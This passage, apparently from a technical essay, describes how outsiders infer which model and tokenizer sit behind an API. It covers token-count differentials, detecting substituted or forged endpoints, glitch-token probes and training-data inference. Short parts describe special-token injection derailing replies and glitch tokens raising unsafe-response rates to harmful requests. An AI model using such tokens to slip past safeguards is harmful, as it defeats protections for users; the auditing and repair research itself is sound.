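For Step 3.7 Flash, even the constant was the same size as for the GLM models. An auditor who asked only short questions could have named the wrong developer. Xi therefore requires at least one long Chinese text and one long English text, and rejects a candidate if the differential changes by even a single token.

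The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of length, because Xi allowed the differential to vary by up to two tokens on the short prompts but allowed no variation on the full set. Kimi K3 passed on the short prompts only because of this allowance. Three other models, from the ERNIE, MiMo and Qwen lines, failed an exact test even on the short prompts.

Zero tolerance is also slightly less strict than it sounds, because Xi first removes texts for which the anonymous model's count varies between rounds. In a separate run with 16 texts, Ox Alpha counted 105 tokens for one text in one round and 20 in another, while the candidates counted 30 both times. Only the first count fits the constant difference of 75. No tokenizer would produce both counts from the same input, so the cause must lie somewhere in the serving stack. Xi dropped that text and found a difference of 75 on the other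 15.

On 26 August Zhipu announced that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash and released the weights. The next day Xi repeated four of the measurements on the model's public endpoint at OpenRouter and on Zhipu's own API. The two short identity questions, one in Chinese and one in English, each fell from 102 tokens to 27. The long Chinese text fell from 198 to 123, and the long English text from 197 to 122. All four counts were therefore 75 lower than on Ox Alpha. The public model also named Z.ai, Zhipu's brand, as its developer, which Ox Alpha had never done. The extra 75 tokens may have been instructions that prevented Ox Alpha from naming its developer, although Xi could not see them.

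The announcement also showed that a shared tokenizer does not imply a shared architecture. GLM-5.3-Flash uses the tokenizer of the other GLM-5 models, but its new architecture combines linear and sparse attention and activates only 18 billion of its 320 billion parameters at a time. A researcher who inferred from the constant of 75 that Ox Alpha had the same architecture as GLM-5.2 would have been wrong.

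The counts could not distinguish GLM-5.2 from GLM-5.3 either, since both gave 75. Xi inferred the version from OpenRouter's catalogue, which lists technical limits for each model. Of 422 models, only six had the same maximum input and output lengths as Ox Alpha, and other settings pointed to GLM-5.3.

This is one successful test of the method. Xi kept dated measurements from 23 August but did not publish a prediction with an independent timestamp before the announcement. Other users had reached the same conclusion about the family by then, and one of them had been the first to report the constant offset.

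### A mismatch that exposed a substitution

In one case in Parikh's study, the differential ruled out a tokenizer. An OpenRouter provider offered an endpoint under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Its token counts were usually 3 higher than those of other providers' Maverick endpoints, which a short hidden prompt could explain. But on one message the difference was 4, so Parikh sent three more messages and compared the billed token counts.

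| Message | Suspect endpoint | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for today's date | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Asks the model to quote its instructions | 43 | 43 | 40 |
| Asks for the model's name and maker | 24 | 24 | 21 |

The surplus over the genuine Maverick endpoints was not constant, at 5, 3 and 3 tokens. The difference from Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, was zero every time. Zero is more informative than any other constant because the hidden text must also match in length, and the first message becomes a test too.

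Three short messages would still be weak evidence on their own, but the endpoint also called itself Gemma 4 in two of three samples, and its one-word answers to everyday questions were much closer to Gemma's than to Maverick's. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts, and the endpoint later disappeared from its list.

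Xi also simulated an operator replacing one model with another without disclosing it. While the endpoint served GLM-5.3, its differential from a reference copy was zero on all five texts. After a switch to GPT-4o mini, it ranged from −7 to 23. Detecting a switch is easier than identifying an unknown model because the auditor only has to notice that the differential has changed.

### A test on known pairs

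A few successful cases cannot show how often the method fails, so *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) tested it on 24 pairs of known models on OpenRouter. Half of the pairs were models from the same family, such as two sizes of Gemma 4, and half were models from different families. Chen used 12 pairs to develop the test and held back the other 12 to check it. Each model received 30 texts, including Chinese, program code, emoji, web addresses and long repetitive passages, and Chen ran every pair three times, for a total of 4,320 calls.

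Chen does not demand a perfectly constant differential. For each pair, Chen calculates the differential *d*ᵢ on every text *i*, finds the most frequent value *m*, and uses the share of texts that have this value as the score:

*S* = (number of texts with *d*ᵢ = *m*) / (number of texts with counts from both endpoints)

In the invented example above, A and B would score 1, while A and C would score 2/3 because two of the three texts have a differential of 15. Each text counts equally, so a single long passage cannot dominate the result. A run is valid only if both endpoints report counts for at least 80% of the texts, and Chen classifies a pair only if all three runs are valid. The pair's final score is the average of the three runs' scores.

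The score correctly separated all 12 development pairs. The six same-family pairs scored between 0.79 and 1.00, and the six others scored between 0.27 and 0.53. Chen fixed the threshold at 0.725 before turning to the other half.

Only six of the 12 holdout pairs produced enough data. The test classified both different-family pairs correctly but recognised only two of the four same-family pairs. The two it missed were Qwen3.8 Flash with Qwen3.8-27B, and dated versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro. These rates mean little because the samples are so small. The 95% interval is 15% to 85% for the share of same-family pairs the test would recognise, and 34% to 100% for the share of different-family pairs it would correctly reject.

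Chen concludes that token counts can indicate a shared tokenization and request-wrapping stack, but that a failed match does not rule out a common family. The method may have been right about the tokenizers even when it failed to match two models from the same family, because Chen assigned the family labels from the models' public names and did not check whether both models in a pair use the same tokenizer file. If Alibaba gave Qwen3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B different tokenizers, a low score for that pair would correctly indicate the difference.

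Some of Chen's own results suggest that the serving stack caused at least part of the variation. The Qwen3 pair scored 1.00 in two runs and 0.67 in the third, on the same 30 texts. A tokenizer does not change between runs, so something else must have caused the difference. DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro scored 0.79 in the development set under their general names but only 0.43 in the holdout set under their dated names. The underlying models may have differed, or the requests may have reached different providers.

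Routing could easily have such an effect. Parikh found two providers whose DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoints counted 79 more tokens than the others yet behaved like the right model. If OpenRouter sent some of the texts to one of these providers and the rest elsewhere, the differential would jump by 79 even though the tokenizer stayed the same. Chen lists provider routing, template differences, hidden prompts and a changed tokenizer as possible causes, but could not tell them apart.

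### Exact match or threshold

Xi's rule and Chen's threshold give different results for several of the same-family pairs. An exact match means a score of 1.00 in every run, so Chen's figures show where the stricter rule would also have failed.

| Same-family pair | Set | Mean score | Above 0.725? | Constant in all runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.2 | development | 1.00 | yes | yes |
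| Gemma 4 26B and 31B | development | 1.00 | yes | yes |
| Ministral 3B and 8B | development | 1.00 | yes | yes |
| Qwen3.5 9B and 35B | development | 0.94 | yes | no |
| Qwen3 235B and 30B | development | 0.89 | yes | no |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro | development | 0.79 | yes | no |
| Qwen3.8 Flash and 27B | holdout | 0.54 | no | no |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, dated versions | holdout | 0.43 | no | no |

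Xi's practice of discarding unstable texts might correct the result for the Qwen3 pair, which was wrong in only one run. It is less likely to help with the undated DeepSeek V4 pair, whose score stayed between 0.77 and 0.80 in all three runs. The first row independently confirms Xi's result for GLM-5.3-Flash, since Chen used different texts.

A lower threshold recovers some related pairs but also makes coincidences more dangerous, particularly when there are few texts. The highest-scoring unrelated pair in Chen's development set had the same differential on 16 of the 30 texts. If an auditor had picked *k* of those texts at random, the chance that all of them shared this differential would have been

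*P* = C(16, *k*) / C(30, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. This comes to about 14% for three texts, 3% for five and less than 0.1% for ten. The true risk is higher if the texts resemble each other, because tokenizers that agree on one short English question will often agree on the next. Xi declines to calculate a combined probability for the same reason: different tokenizers often share many merges, so their agreements on different texts are not independent.

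In the derivation, a varying differential proves that two models use different tokenizers, but a constant one doesn't prove that they share one. The measurements suggest nearly the opposite weighting. The derivation's conditions fail often enough on real endpoints that a varying differential may have nothing to do with the tokenizer, whereas a differential that stays exactly constant over many long and varied texts is unlikely to occur by accident. None of the six unrelated models in Xi's full comparison had one, and neither did any of the eight unrelated pairs that Chen could measure. Fourteen comparisons are too few to estimate an error rate, and both studies are single-author preprints that rely mainly on one platform. Still, they support treating an exactly constant differential across varied texts as good evidence of a shared tokenizer, though not of shared weights.

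An intermediate score such as 0.79 is a reason to measure again. Parikh had OpenRouter send each request to one named provider, which rules out routing as a cause. Sending every text more than once shows whether the endpoint returns the same count each time. If a developer has published the tokenizers, comparing the files settles whether they are the same.

### Missing and forged counts

The method needs token counts from both endpoints, and Chen often could not get them. Of the six excluded holdout pairs, three failed because of rate limits, one because no provider met the data-policy settings of Chen's account, and two because responses from Google's Gemini models lacked the count. In the holdout set, 157 successful responses had no prompt-token count.

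Chen records such cases as having no result. Counting them as mismatches would have been a serious error, because it would have treated a missing number as evidence of different tokenizers. GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash were one of the pairs with no result because of rate limits, though Xi's measurements suggest that the two would have matched.

Xi had the same difficulty with Big Pickle, an anonymous model on the platform OpenCode Zen. By late August 2026, it had been available for more than eight months without a named developer. The platform did not provide usable token counts, so Xi could compare only Big Pickle's advertised input length with those of known models. From this comparison, Xi judged with low to medium confidence that the model was GLM-5 or GLM-5.1.

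A dishonest operator can also falsify the count instead of withholding it, because the count is a field in the response that any service passing requests on can rewrite. Xi tested this by setting up an endpoint labeled GLM-5.3 that sent requests to a Kimi model. With unaltered counts, the differential from the real GLM-5.3 ranged from −9 to −3, and the method rejected the claim that the endpoint was GLM-5.3. When Xi replaced each count with the one GLM-5.3 would have returned, the differential became zero on every text, and the method accepted the claim.

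Only the model's answers exposed the forgery: when Xi asked the model who it was, it named Kimi and Moonshot AI. Xi proposes using this kind of contradiction between the token counts and the answers to detect forgeries, and the method worked in both a replay of stored data and a live test. However, it works only if the model names its real developer. The operator in Xi's test had not tried to prevent that, whereas Ox Alpha had not named its developer in some 300 attempts to make it do so.

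## What else about the tokenizer can be seen through an API?

An operator can withhold or falsify token counts, but a model's replies also depend on its tokenizer. Outsiders can use those replies to learn about the tokenizer in at least five ways, each of which requires the API to provide something different.

| Test | What the API must offer | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a candidate string back | text queries | whether the string is probably a single under-trained token |
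| Type a special token | text queries that reach the tokenizer unfiltered | whether the string acts as a control signal |
| Limit the reply to a few tokens | a maximum output length | where each token of the reply ends |
| Watch the reply arrive | streaming | where some of the tokens end |
| Measure confidence | token probabilities | which vocabulary entries the model handles badly |

### Failure to repeat a string

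A string that is a single under-trained token in one vocabulary usually splits into several ordinary tokens in another. A model with the first vocabulary may therefore fail to copy a string that a model with the second can copy. Choosing strings to test is difficult. Land and Bartolo took theirs from open models and published tokenizers, and tried them on closed models in 2024.

Their prompt asks the model to reformat Python code containing a list of passwords, which include the candidate strings. The model must put each password on its own line without changing it. Some passwords begin with a label such as "Mistral:", which keeps the candidate away from the opening quotation mark. Models often drop a space right after that mark, even before normal tokens, and this would look like a glitch.

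For the French company Mistral, the list combined strings from Llama 2 with strings from Mistral's own open models. Mistral's closed "medium" model failed on strings that are under-trained in Llama 2, while its "large" model failed on those typical of Mistral's open models. The result for "medium" is consistent with an earlier leak: an early version of the model, leaked as "miqu", showed signs of being derived from Llama 2 70B. The repetition test is evidence only about the tokenizer, so it can't confirm that the model itself was derived from Llama 2.

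Anthropic published a tokenizer for Claude 2 in its software kit. Land and Bartolo searched it for long tokens that form part of even longer ones, such as "TrileptonPatTuple" in "TrileptonPatTupleMC", since merges often leave such fragments untrained. Some of these strings caused trouble for Claude 2.1, but none did for the Claude 3 models. A change of tokenizer probably explains the difference, since according to comments in the kit, the published tokenizer is not accurate for Claude 3.

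OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, and several open models build on the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Land and Bartolo could therefore find under-trained tokens in the weights of those open models and test them on OpenAI's closed models. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o failed on many of them. In some replies, the model replaced the string with another and treated the two as identical, while other replies degenerated into repetition. GPT-4o uses a larger vocabulary with glitch tokens of its own, including several that seem to come from Chinese lottery advertisements.

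Different vocabularies can share a glitch token, so a single failure does not identify which one a model uses. In June 2023 the blogger Simon Willison noted that GPT-4 turned " davidjl" into "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL", but the same username is a token in GPT-2's older vocabulary. The token " ForCanBeConverted" is under-trained in Qwen1.5, StableLM2 and Llama 3, which all build on GPT-4's vocabulary. The string "krvldkf" is more specific because it is one of about 28,000 tokens that Meta added for Llama 3. Including such added tokens in a test helps an outsider distinguish a vocabulary from an extended copy.

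### Newer models and misleading replies

The same approach still worked on a model from 2025. That year, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss and its tokenizer, an extended version of GPT-4o's. Outsiders can look for unusual rows in the gpt-oss embedding table and try the corresponding strings on closed OpenAI models. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 returned a different word, apparently Malayalam for "people".

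Tang and colleagues cite 2026 reports of glitches in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. The Opus 5 case is probably unrelated to under-trained tokens. Hruss (2026), in *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, reports that the message "see the below", followed by a dash, produced long, unrelated replies. Hruss first suspected that Claude was displaying other users' prompts, but came to think that it was continuing a message that looked unfinished, as a base model would. Asking it to "see the math proof below" produced a proof.

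A row of spaced hyphens has a similar effect. *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) reports 649 trials with punctuation and traces the idea to users on X. Some replies began with a colon, as if completing someone else's sentence. Hyphens and dashes are very common in training text, so an unfinished user turn explains the effect better than a rare token does.

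Martin Fell, who searched ChatGPT for glitch tokens, also found false positives. ChatGPT sometimes stopped repeating a list of words where a glitch token should have appeared. But a text with no known glitch token caused the same behaviour in several gpt-3.5-turbo models, so an odd reply is only a reason to test the string further.

### Reactions to special tokens

Special tokens have distinctive spellings that often differ between model families. If a user types one, a carefully configured service encodes it as ordinary characters and nothing unusual happens. Other services convert it into the actual control token, and the model's reply may stop, leave part of the message unanswered or switch to another subject.

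In *Little Bobby ‹|endoftext|›*, Carlini (2023) describes asking GPT-4 about code for GPT-2's tokenizer and getting a reply that turned to obesity. The text contained the marker for the end of a document. This marker separates unrelated texts during training, so a model that receives it tends to start on something new. Carlini compares the effect to command injection, an attack in which a program executes part of its input as an instruction.

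Such a reaction is weak evidence about the vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-4 have different vocabularies but use the same end-of-text marker, which StarCoder2 also uses. StarCoder2's tokenizer inserts the marker when the input contains a certain byte that its vocabulary lacks. Models can also learn another family's markers as ordinary text. Land and Bartolo found that some special tokens they expected to be untrained had apparently appeared in the training data, probably in code and in guides to language models.

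Special tokens in a reply can be more informative if the user has not typed them. During the repetition tests, Mistral's "large" model occasionally produced a marker for tool calls and a numbered control token. The tokenizer of Mistral's open 8x22B model later turned out to contain both. A numbered control token is unlikely to come from a programming guide, so the match is fairly good evidence that the two models had overlapping vocabularies.

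The software that serves a model sometimes reveals the model's origin directly, without any evidence from the tokenizer. In April 2024 an undocumented model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. Willison (2024), in *My notes on gpt2-chatbot*, judged its answers comparable to those of GPT-4 Turbo and sometimes better. People suspected that OpenAI was testing a new model. Willison (2024) explains in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI* that a rate-limit error message confirmed the link to OpenAI by exposing details of the company's API platform.

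### Where the reply breaks off

Many APIs let users set a maximum number of output tokens. An outsider can ask the model to repeat a string with a limit of one token, then two, then three. If the full reply consists of the tokens *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ, a limit of *k* returns only the first *k*. The text added when the limit rises from *k* − 1 to *k* is the token *t*ₖ.

Limiting the number of tokens a model returns can distinguish tokenizers that produce equal counts. For example, the two versions of the toy vocabulary give the same count for a text with "pun" followed by "bun". But with a limit of one token, a model with the original vocabulary would return "pun", while a model with the other would return only "p".

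Token boundaries contain much more information than token counts. If every token contains at least one character, a string of *n* characters has *n* possible counts and 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible sets of boundaries. For a string of 15 digits, that makes 15 counts and 16,384 sets of boundaries, though real tokenizers use only a few of those sets.

The test works only if the model copies the string exactly and starts immediately. An opening "Sure" uses up part of the limit, and in some services hidden reasoning does too. A model can also write a word in smaller pieces than its tokenizer would use for that word in a prompt. Comparing several strings and repeating each query reduces these risks. An operator who passes requests on to another model can hide the boundaries by trimming the replies.

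Users made claims about tokenization in the dispute over Reflection 70B. The developer Matt Shumer had presented the model in September 2024 as an improved version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The testing firm Artificial Analysis said, in a statement that Enigrand reposted in *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM"*, that the published weights did worse than Llama 3.1 70B. A private API performed much better, but the firm could not verify which model it was testing.

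Some users concluded that the API was passing requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Report*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, gileneo listed tokenization as evidence, along with a leaked system message and answers that seemed to come from Claude. Another user objected that the weights behaved differently when run locally. Enigrand, in *Reflection-Llama-3.1-70B was sonnet 3.5*, replied that this missed the point because the claim was about the tokenizer behind the API. If that tokenizer differed from the published model's, the API was not serving the published model.

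Glaive AI, which hosted the API, disputed this. According to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report*, Glaive's founder, Chaudhary, said in a post-mortem that some of the strange behaviour was reproducible but that the API had not used Claude or filtered words. Shumer did concede that the model had not reached the benchmark scores he first reported, according to The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance* (2024).

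The affair is therefore not a confirmed success for tokenizer tests. A reliable truncation test could have ruled out Llama's tokenizer, and so the published model, but it could not alone have shown that Claude wrote the answers. Its result would also have applied only to the time of the test. *Reflection 70B*, an online account of the affair, mentions screenshots that allegedly showed the API switching between Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and a Llama model.

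### Boundaries in streamed replies

Many services stream a reply, sending it in chunks while the model is still writing. If each chunk contains one token, an outsider can read all the token boundaries from a single reply without repeating the query with different limits.

Services can also put several tokens in one chunk, or wait until a multi-byte character is complete. A boundary between chunks is then still a boundary between tokens, but there may be other token boundaries inside a chunk. If "hugs" arrives as "hug" and "s", the tokenizer probably does not treat it as a single token, but if it arrives whole, the model may have produced one token or two. A split is not evidence about the tokenizer if the service divides the text by length or at spaces, so the outsider should check whether the chunks ever end inside a word.

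### Low-confidence predictions

Some APIs return the most likely next tokens with their probabilities. This output shows token boundaries directly and lets an outsider search for glitch tokens without access to the weights. *AnomaLLMy* (Waligóra, 2024) used it to search for glitch tokens in GPT-4, whose vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens is public.

Waligóra told GPT-4 to repeat the user's message exactly and sent it every vocabulary entry in turn. For each one, the API generated a single token and returned the five most likely candidates. Write *p*₁ to *p*₅ for their probabilities, from highest to lowest. Waligóra computed three measures:

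*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

*r* = 1 − Σᵢ *p*ᵢ

*g* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

*H* is the entropy of the five candidates, *r* is the probability left for all other tokens, and *g* is the lead of the best candidate over the next. For a normal token, GPT-4 should be almost certain of the answer. The average top probability was 97.85%, and the average lead was 96.15 percentage points. Waligóra marked an entry as suspicious if *H* was above 1, *r* was above 0.1 or *g* was below 0.5.

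The suspicious entries then went through ten more runs at temperature 1, where the software samples from the probabilities instead of always taking the top token. An entry counted as anomalous if at least one answer failed to repeat it, ignoring differences in spaces and capitals, and as a major anomaly if most answers failed. This gave 413 major and 65 minor anomalies. The whole search took about 20 hours and cost $24.39, with $19.00 for the first scan and $5.39 for the second.

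The 478 anomalies are roughly 0.5% of the vocabulary, within the range Land and Bartolo found typical of open models. Another 1,143 flagged entries were false alarms, so fewer than a third of those flagged were real anomalies. Many false alarms came from near-identical tokens. For example, given "project" with a tab in front, GPT-4 divided the probability between versions with a tab, a space and capital letters. The first scan can also miss tokens, because a model that confidently gives the same wrong answer every time would pass all three thresholds.

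Several major anomalies produced API errors or an empty list of probabilities rather than just a wrong word. In a separate test, Waligóra gave GPT-4 a short C program with a function named "atrigesimal", which is a single token. GPT-4 called the function by five different wrong names, including "webElementX" and "richTextPanel", but correctly predicted that the program would print 42.

With a space in front, "atrigesimal" becomes three tokens and the anomaly disappears. The same check is useful for any suspected glitch token. If adding or removing a space changes the tokenization and stops the failure, the token is probably the cause. If the same odd reply appears however the tokenizer splits the string, the cause is more likely the wording, a filter or the chat template.

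The method needs a candidate vocabulary, so it cannot reconstruct an unknown tokenizer from scratch. An outsider could instead test an unidentified model on the anomalies found in several known vocabularies and see which set it fails on. It is a separate question how far the specific wrong answers can also identify a base model.

### Why a missing glitch proves little

A model that copies every candidate string correctly may still use the suspected tokenizer. Its developer may have trained it on text in which the strings were common, as probably happened with " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-2, or fixed the problem later, as OpenAI apparently did for ChatGPT in February 2023. Land and Bartolo also suggest that operators filter such strings from the input. The tester may also have misplaced a space or quotation mark, so that the tokenizer never produced the token.

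In GlitchPatch, published in October 2026, Tang and colleagues propose repairing the tokenization without changing the model. One of their examples is the glitch token "fortawesome", which made a model describe a fort-building game. When given "fort awesome" instead, the model correctly described an icon library.

Deleting the merge rule that creates a glitch token can fix that token, but it damages others. Without the rule for "rastructure", for example, the tokenizer can no longer build "Infrastructure" as one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting the rules fixed 36.82% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.73% of the normal ones. The share of the vocabulary that failed at least one test rose from 17.17% to 18.91%.

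GlitchPatch changes only the token IDs that the model receives, not the merge rules. For each known glitch token, it looks for sequences of normal tokens that spell the same bytes. It ranks these sequences with a quick estimate of how reliably the model handles their parts, then tests up to eight in complete prompts. The best one goes into a replacement table if it also passes a separate set of prompts. When a user types the string, the service uses the table to replace the glitch token's ID with the chosen sequence.

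Tang and colleagues tested GlitchPatch on ten open models, using the repetition, spelling and character-count tasks described earlier. It fixed 85.10% of the glitch tokens on average, compared with 70.73% for the best of three methods that alter the model's internals. The average share of glitch tokens in the vocabulary fell from 14.88% to 2.27%. No normal token became a glitch token, because the table never replaces normal tokens. Processing time rose by less than 0.1% on average.

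The repair also reduced the models' rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests with inserted glitch tokens from 23.4% to 6.1%.

In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens have no replacement because they are single bytes or other short units that no sequence of normal tokens can spell. The operator must also rebuild the table whenever the weights or the tokenizer change. For the models in the study, this took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight A100 processors.

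Such a repair would make a short list of famous glitch tokens nearly useless to an outsider, but a longer list could still work. The average fix rate is 82.24% if a token counts as a glitch token only when the model fails to repeat it. At that rate, three or four of 20 randomly chosen glitch tokens would still fail, and the chance that all 20 would pass is about 2% if the repairs are independent. More demanding prompts reveal more failures. When five of the models had to copy text containing the glitch tokens verbatim, the repair raised accuracy from 39.5% to 65.7%, so about a third of the copies were still wrong.

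The substitution could also raise the reported token count, because it replaces one token with as many as nine. If the service counts tokens after the substitution, the count for the string will be higher than the published tokenizer gives, but if it counts them before, the two will match.

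## What do glitch tokens say about the training data?

A glitch token's presence in the vocabulary is evidence about the text used to build the tokenizer, and a model's failure to handle the token is evidence about the text used to train the model. These texts may have little in common when a developer adopts someone else's tokenizer. For example, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was frequent in OpenAI's tokenizer corpus but probably rare or missing in the text that GPT-J's developers used.

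### Merge order and the data mixture

BPE merges the most frequent pair first, so the merge order shows which pairs were frequent in the tokenizer's corpus. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this order to estimate how much of the corpus was in each language, how much was code and how much came from books.

The toy corpora from the first section show the principle. In the original, "ug" occurs 20 times and "un" 16 times. In the version with 30 occurrences of "bun", "ug" still occurs 20 times but "un" occurs 42 times. Suppose somebody builds a tokenizer on many copies of both, and a share α of the copies are of the original. If the first merge is "u" and "g", then

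20 ≥ 16α + 42(1 − α)

This gives α ≥ 0.85, so the original must make up at least 85% of the mixture.

A real merge list provides thousands of such constraints. Hayase and colleagues take a sample of text for each category *i*. Before each merge, they apply all earlier merges to the samples and count the pairs. Write *c*ᵢ(*p*) for the count of pair *p* in sample *i*, adjusted for the size of the sample, and *m* for the pair that the tokenizer merged next. The shares αᵢ must then satisfy

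Σᵢ αᵢ *c*ᵢ(*m*) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ *c*ᵢ(*p*) for every other pair *p*

The samples are not the tokenizer's actual corpus, so some of these inequalities will fail slightly. A linear program, a standard method for optimising under constraints, finds the shares that violate them least.

Hayase and colleagues measured the accuracy by building 100 tokenizers on known mixtures for each setting. The table shows typical errors for mixtures of five categories, converted from their mean squared errors into percentage points.

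| Method | Natural languages | Programming languages | Kinds of English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge order | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.3 |
| Better of two simpler methods | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Random guess | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The simpler methods measure how compactly the tokenizer encodes each category, or count the vocabulary entries that seem to belong to it. Different kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, are the hardest to separate because they share most of their words.

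These results are for samples from the same source as the tokenizer's corpus. In another test, Hayase and colleagues trained tokenizers on web pages in ten languages but took their samples from Wikipedia. The typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 percentage points. Outsiders do not know the sources behind a commercial tokenizer, so the larger error is more realistic.

The method estimates that the training data was 99% English for GPT-2's tokenizer, 63% code for the tokenizer shared by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 39% non-English text for GPT-4o's. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer from OpenAI and added 27,744 of its own. Only the added merges are evidence about text that Meta chose, and the estimate for them is 48% non-English text and 30% code.

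Estimates of a tokenizer's training data may not apply to the model, as the original Llama shows. Meta reported that about 82% of Llama's training text came from two collections of web pages and 4.5% from books, while the estimates for its tokenizer are 11% web pages and 23% books. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta built the tokenizer on different text. Part of the gap could also be error, because the method is least accurate at distinctions like the one between web pages and books.

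### Single files and rare strings

A single odd token can come from a very small source. Besides the Latin filler text and the Wordle list in StarCoder2's published corpus, Land and Bartolo traced tokens such as "BjKPZFq" to a single document of base-64 strings, which represent binary data as letters and digits. Such a token is good evidence that a particular file was in the tokenizer's corpus, but it is little help in estimating how much similar text the corpus contained.

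*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the first attempts to use this to test whether a given dataset was in the corpus. It also reports that the tokenizers of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 contain distinctive tokens that could be used for such a test.

Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain which tokens are useful. In their simplified model of BPE, a string *t* gets an entry if its count in the corpus, *n*(*t*), reaches some threshold θ. If the corpus includes a dataset *D*, the condition is

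*n*(*t*) = *n*_other(*t*) + *n*_D(*t*) ≥ θ

A common string passes the threshold with or without *D*, but a string that is frequent in *D* and rare elsewhere may pass only if the corpus includes *D*. Such a string's presence in the vocabulary is therefore evidence that the corpus included *D*.

Jain and colleagues identify rare tokens by building between 8 and 20 "shadow" tokenizers on similar text, including *D* in only some of the corpora. They encode *D* with the target tokenizer and measure what share of the resulting tokens appears in few shadow vocabularies. If this share is higher than it is for the shadow tokenizers built without *D*, the target's corpus probably contained *D*. The test was more accurate overall than the best earlier one, which used 96 shadow tokenizers. It did not always do better when the researchers allowed only 1% false positives, which matters to anyone who wants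 to accuse a company of using a dataset.

In this model, merge order gives no further information to an outsider who already knows which tokens exist. This is compatible with the results of Hayase and colleagues because they estimate the shares of very large categories. Changing the share of code from 10% to 40% shifts thousands of merges, while one dataset may add only a few rare entries at the end of the list.

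### One vocabulary, several training corpora

These methods all concern the tokenizer's corpus. To learn about the text a model trained on, researchers can compare models that share a tokenizer. Any difference in their under-trained tokens must come from something other than the vocabulary.

Some overlap in untrained entries is inevitable. The toy tokenizer never uses its entries for g, h, n and u on its own corpus, so any two models trained on that text would leave those four untrained. If one developer's text also lacked the word "pun", only that developer's model would leave the "pun" entry untrained, and that entry alone would reveal a difference between the two training corpora.

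The table gives Land and Bartolo's results for models whose tokenizers are the same or extend one another. They tested the 2% shortlist from each vocabulary.

| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed under-trained | Tested | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | 49 | 999 | 5% |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 | 999 | 7% |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 | 999 | 20% |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 | 999 | 10% |
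| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 | 993 | 1% |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 | 993 | 1% |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 | 993 | 18% |
| GPT-4, slightly modified | StableLM2 12B | 138 | 1,997 | 7% |
| GPT-4, extended | Llama 3 8B | 556 | 2,540 | 22% |
| GPT-4, extended | Llama 3 70B | 462 | 2,540 | 18% |
| GPT-4, extended | Qwen1.5 32B | 2,450 | 2,966 | 83% |
| GPT-4, extended | Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 2,047 | 2,968 | 69% |
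| Llama 2 | Llama 2 7B | 20 | 639 | 3% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 70B | 32 | 639 | 5% |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B v0.3 | 53 | 637 | 8% |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B | 44 | 637 | 7% |
| Mistral, extended | Rakuten 7B | 66 | 957 | 7% |
| Command R | Command R | 306 | 5,012 | 6% |
| Command R | Command R+ | 75 | 5,012 | 1% |
| Gemma | Gemma 2B | 3,161 | 5,117 | 62% |
| Gemma | Gemma 7B | 800 | 5,117 | 16% |

The three models with the GPT-NeoX tokenizer make the clearest comparison. GPT-NeoX trained on The Pile, the dataset used to build its tokenizer, and has 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. Pythia has nearly as few. OLMo, whose developers reused the tokenizer, has 178. The fragment "FFIRMED" is under-trained in all three, as one would expect from the shared vocabulary alone. OLMo's additional under-trained tokens include many made of punctuation, which may mean that its developers formatted or cleaned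 their text differently. They also include "medscimonit", which looks like an abbreviation of the journal title *Medical Science Monitor*.

GPT-J and Phi-2 have more under-trained tokens than GPT-2. Land and Bartolo think this is because the two models' training text differed more from the text used to build the tokenizer.

Some gaps in the table have no such explanation. Gemma 2B has four times as many confirmed tokens as Gemma 7B, and Command R has four times as many as Command R+, although each pair comes from one developer. A ratio of three to one, as between GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, is therefore weak evidence of different data. OLMo's ratio of nearly 18 to one is much stronger evidence, but the data may not be the only cause. In OLMo v1.7, unlike in GPT-NeoX and Pythia, weight decay also shrinks the rows of tokens missing from the current step, so the model could lose some of what it had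 learned about a rare token before that token appears again. To isolate the effect of the data, somebody would have to train two models with the same settings on different text.

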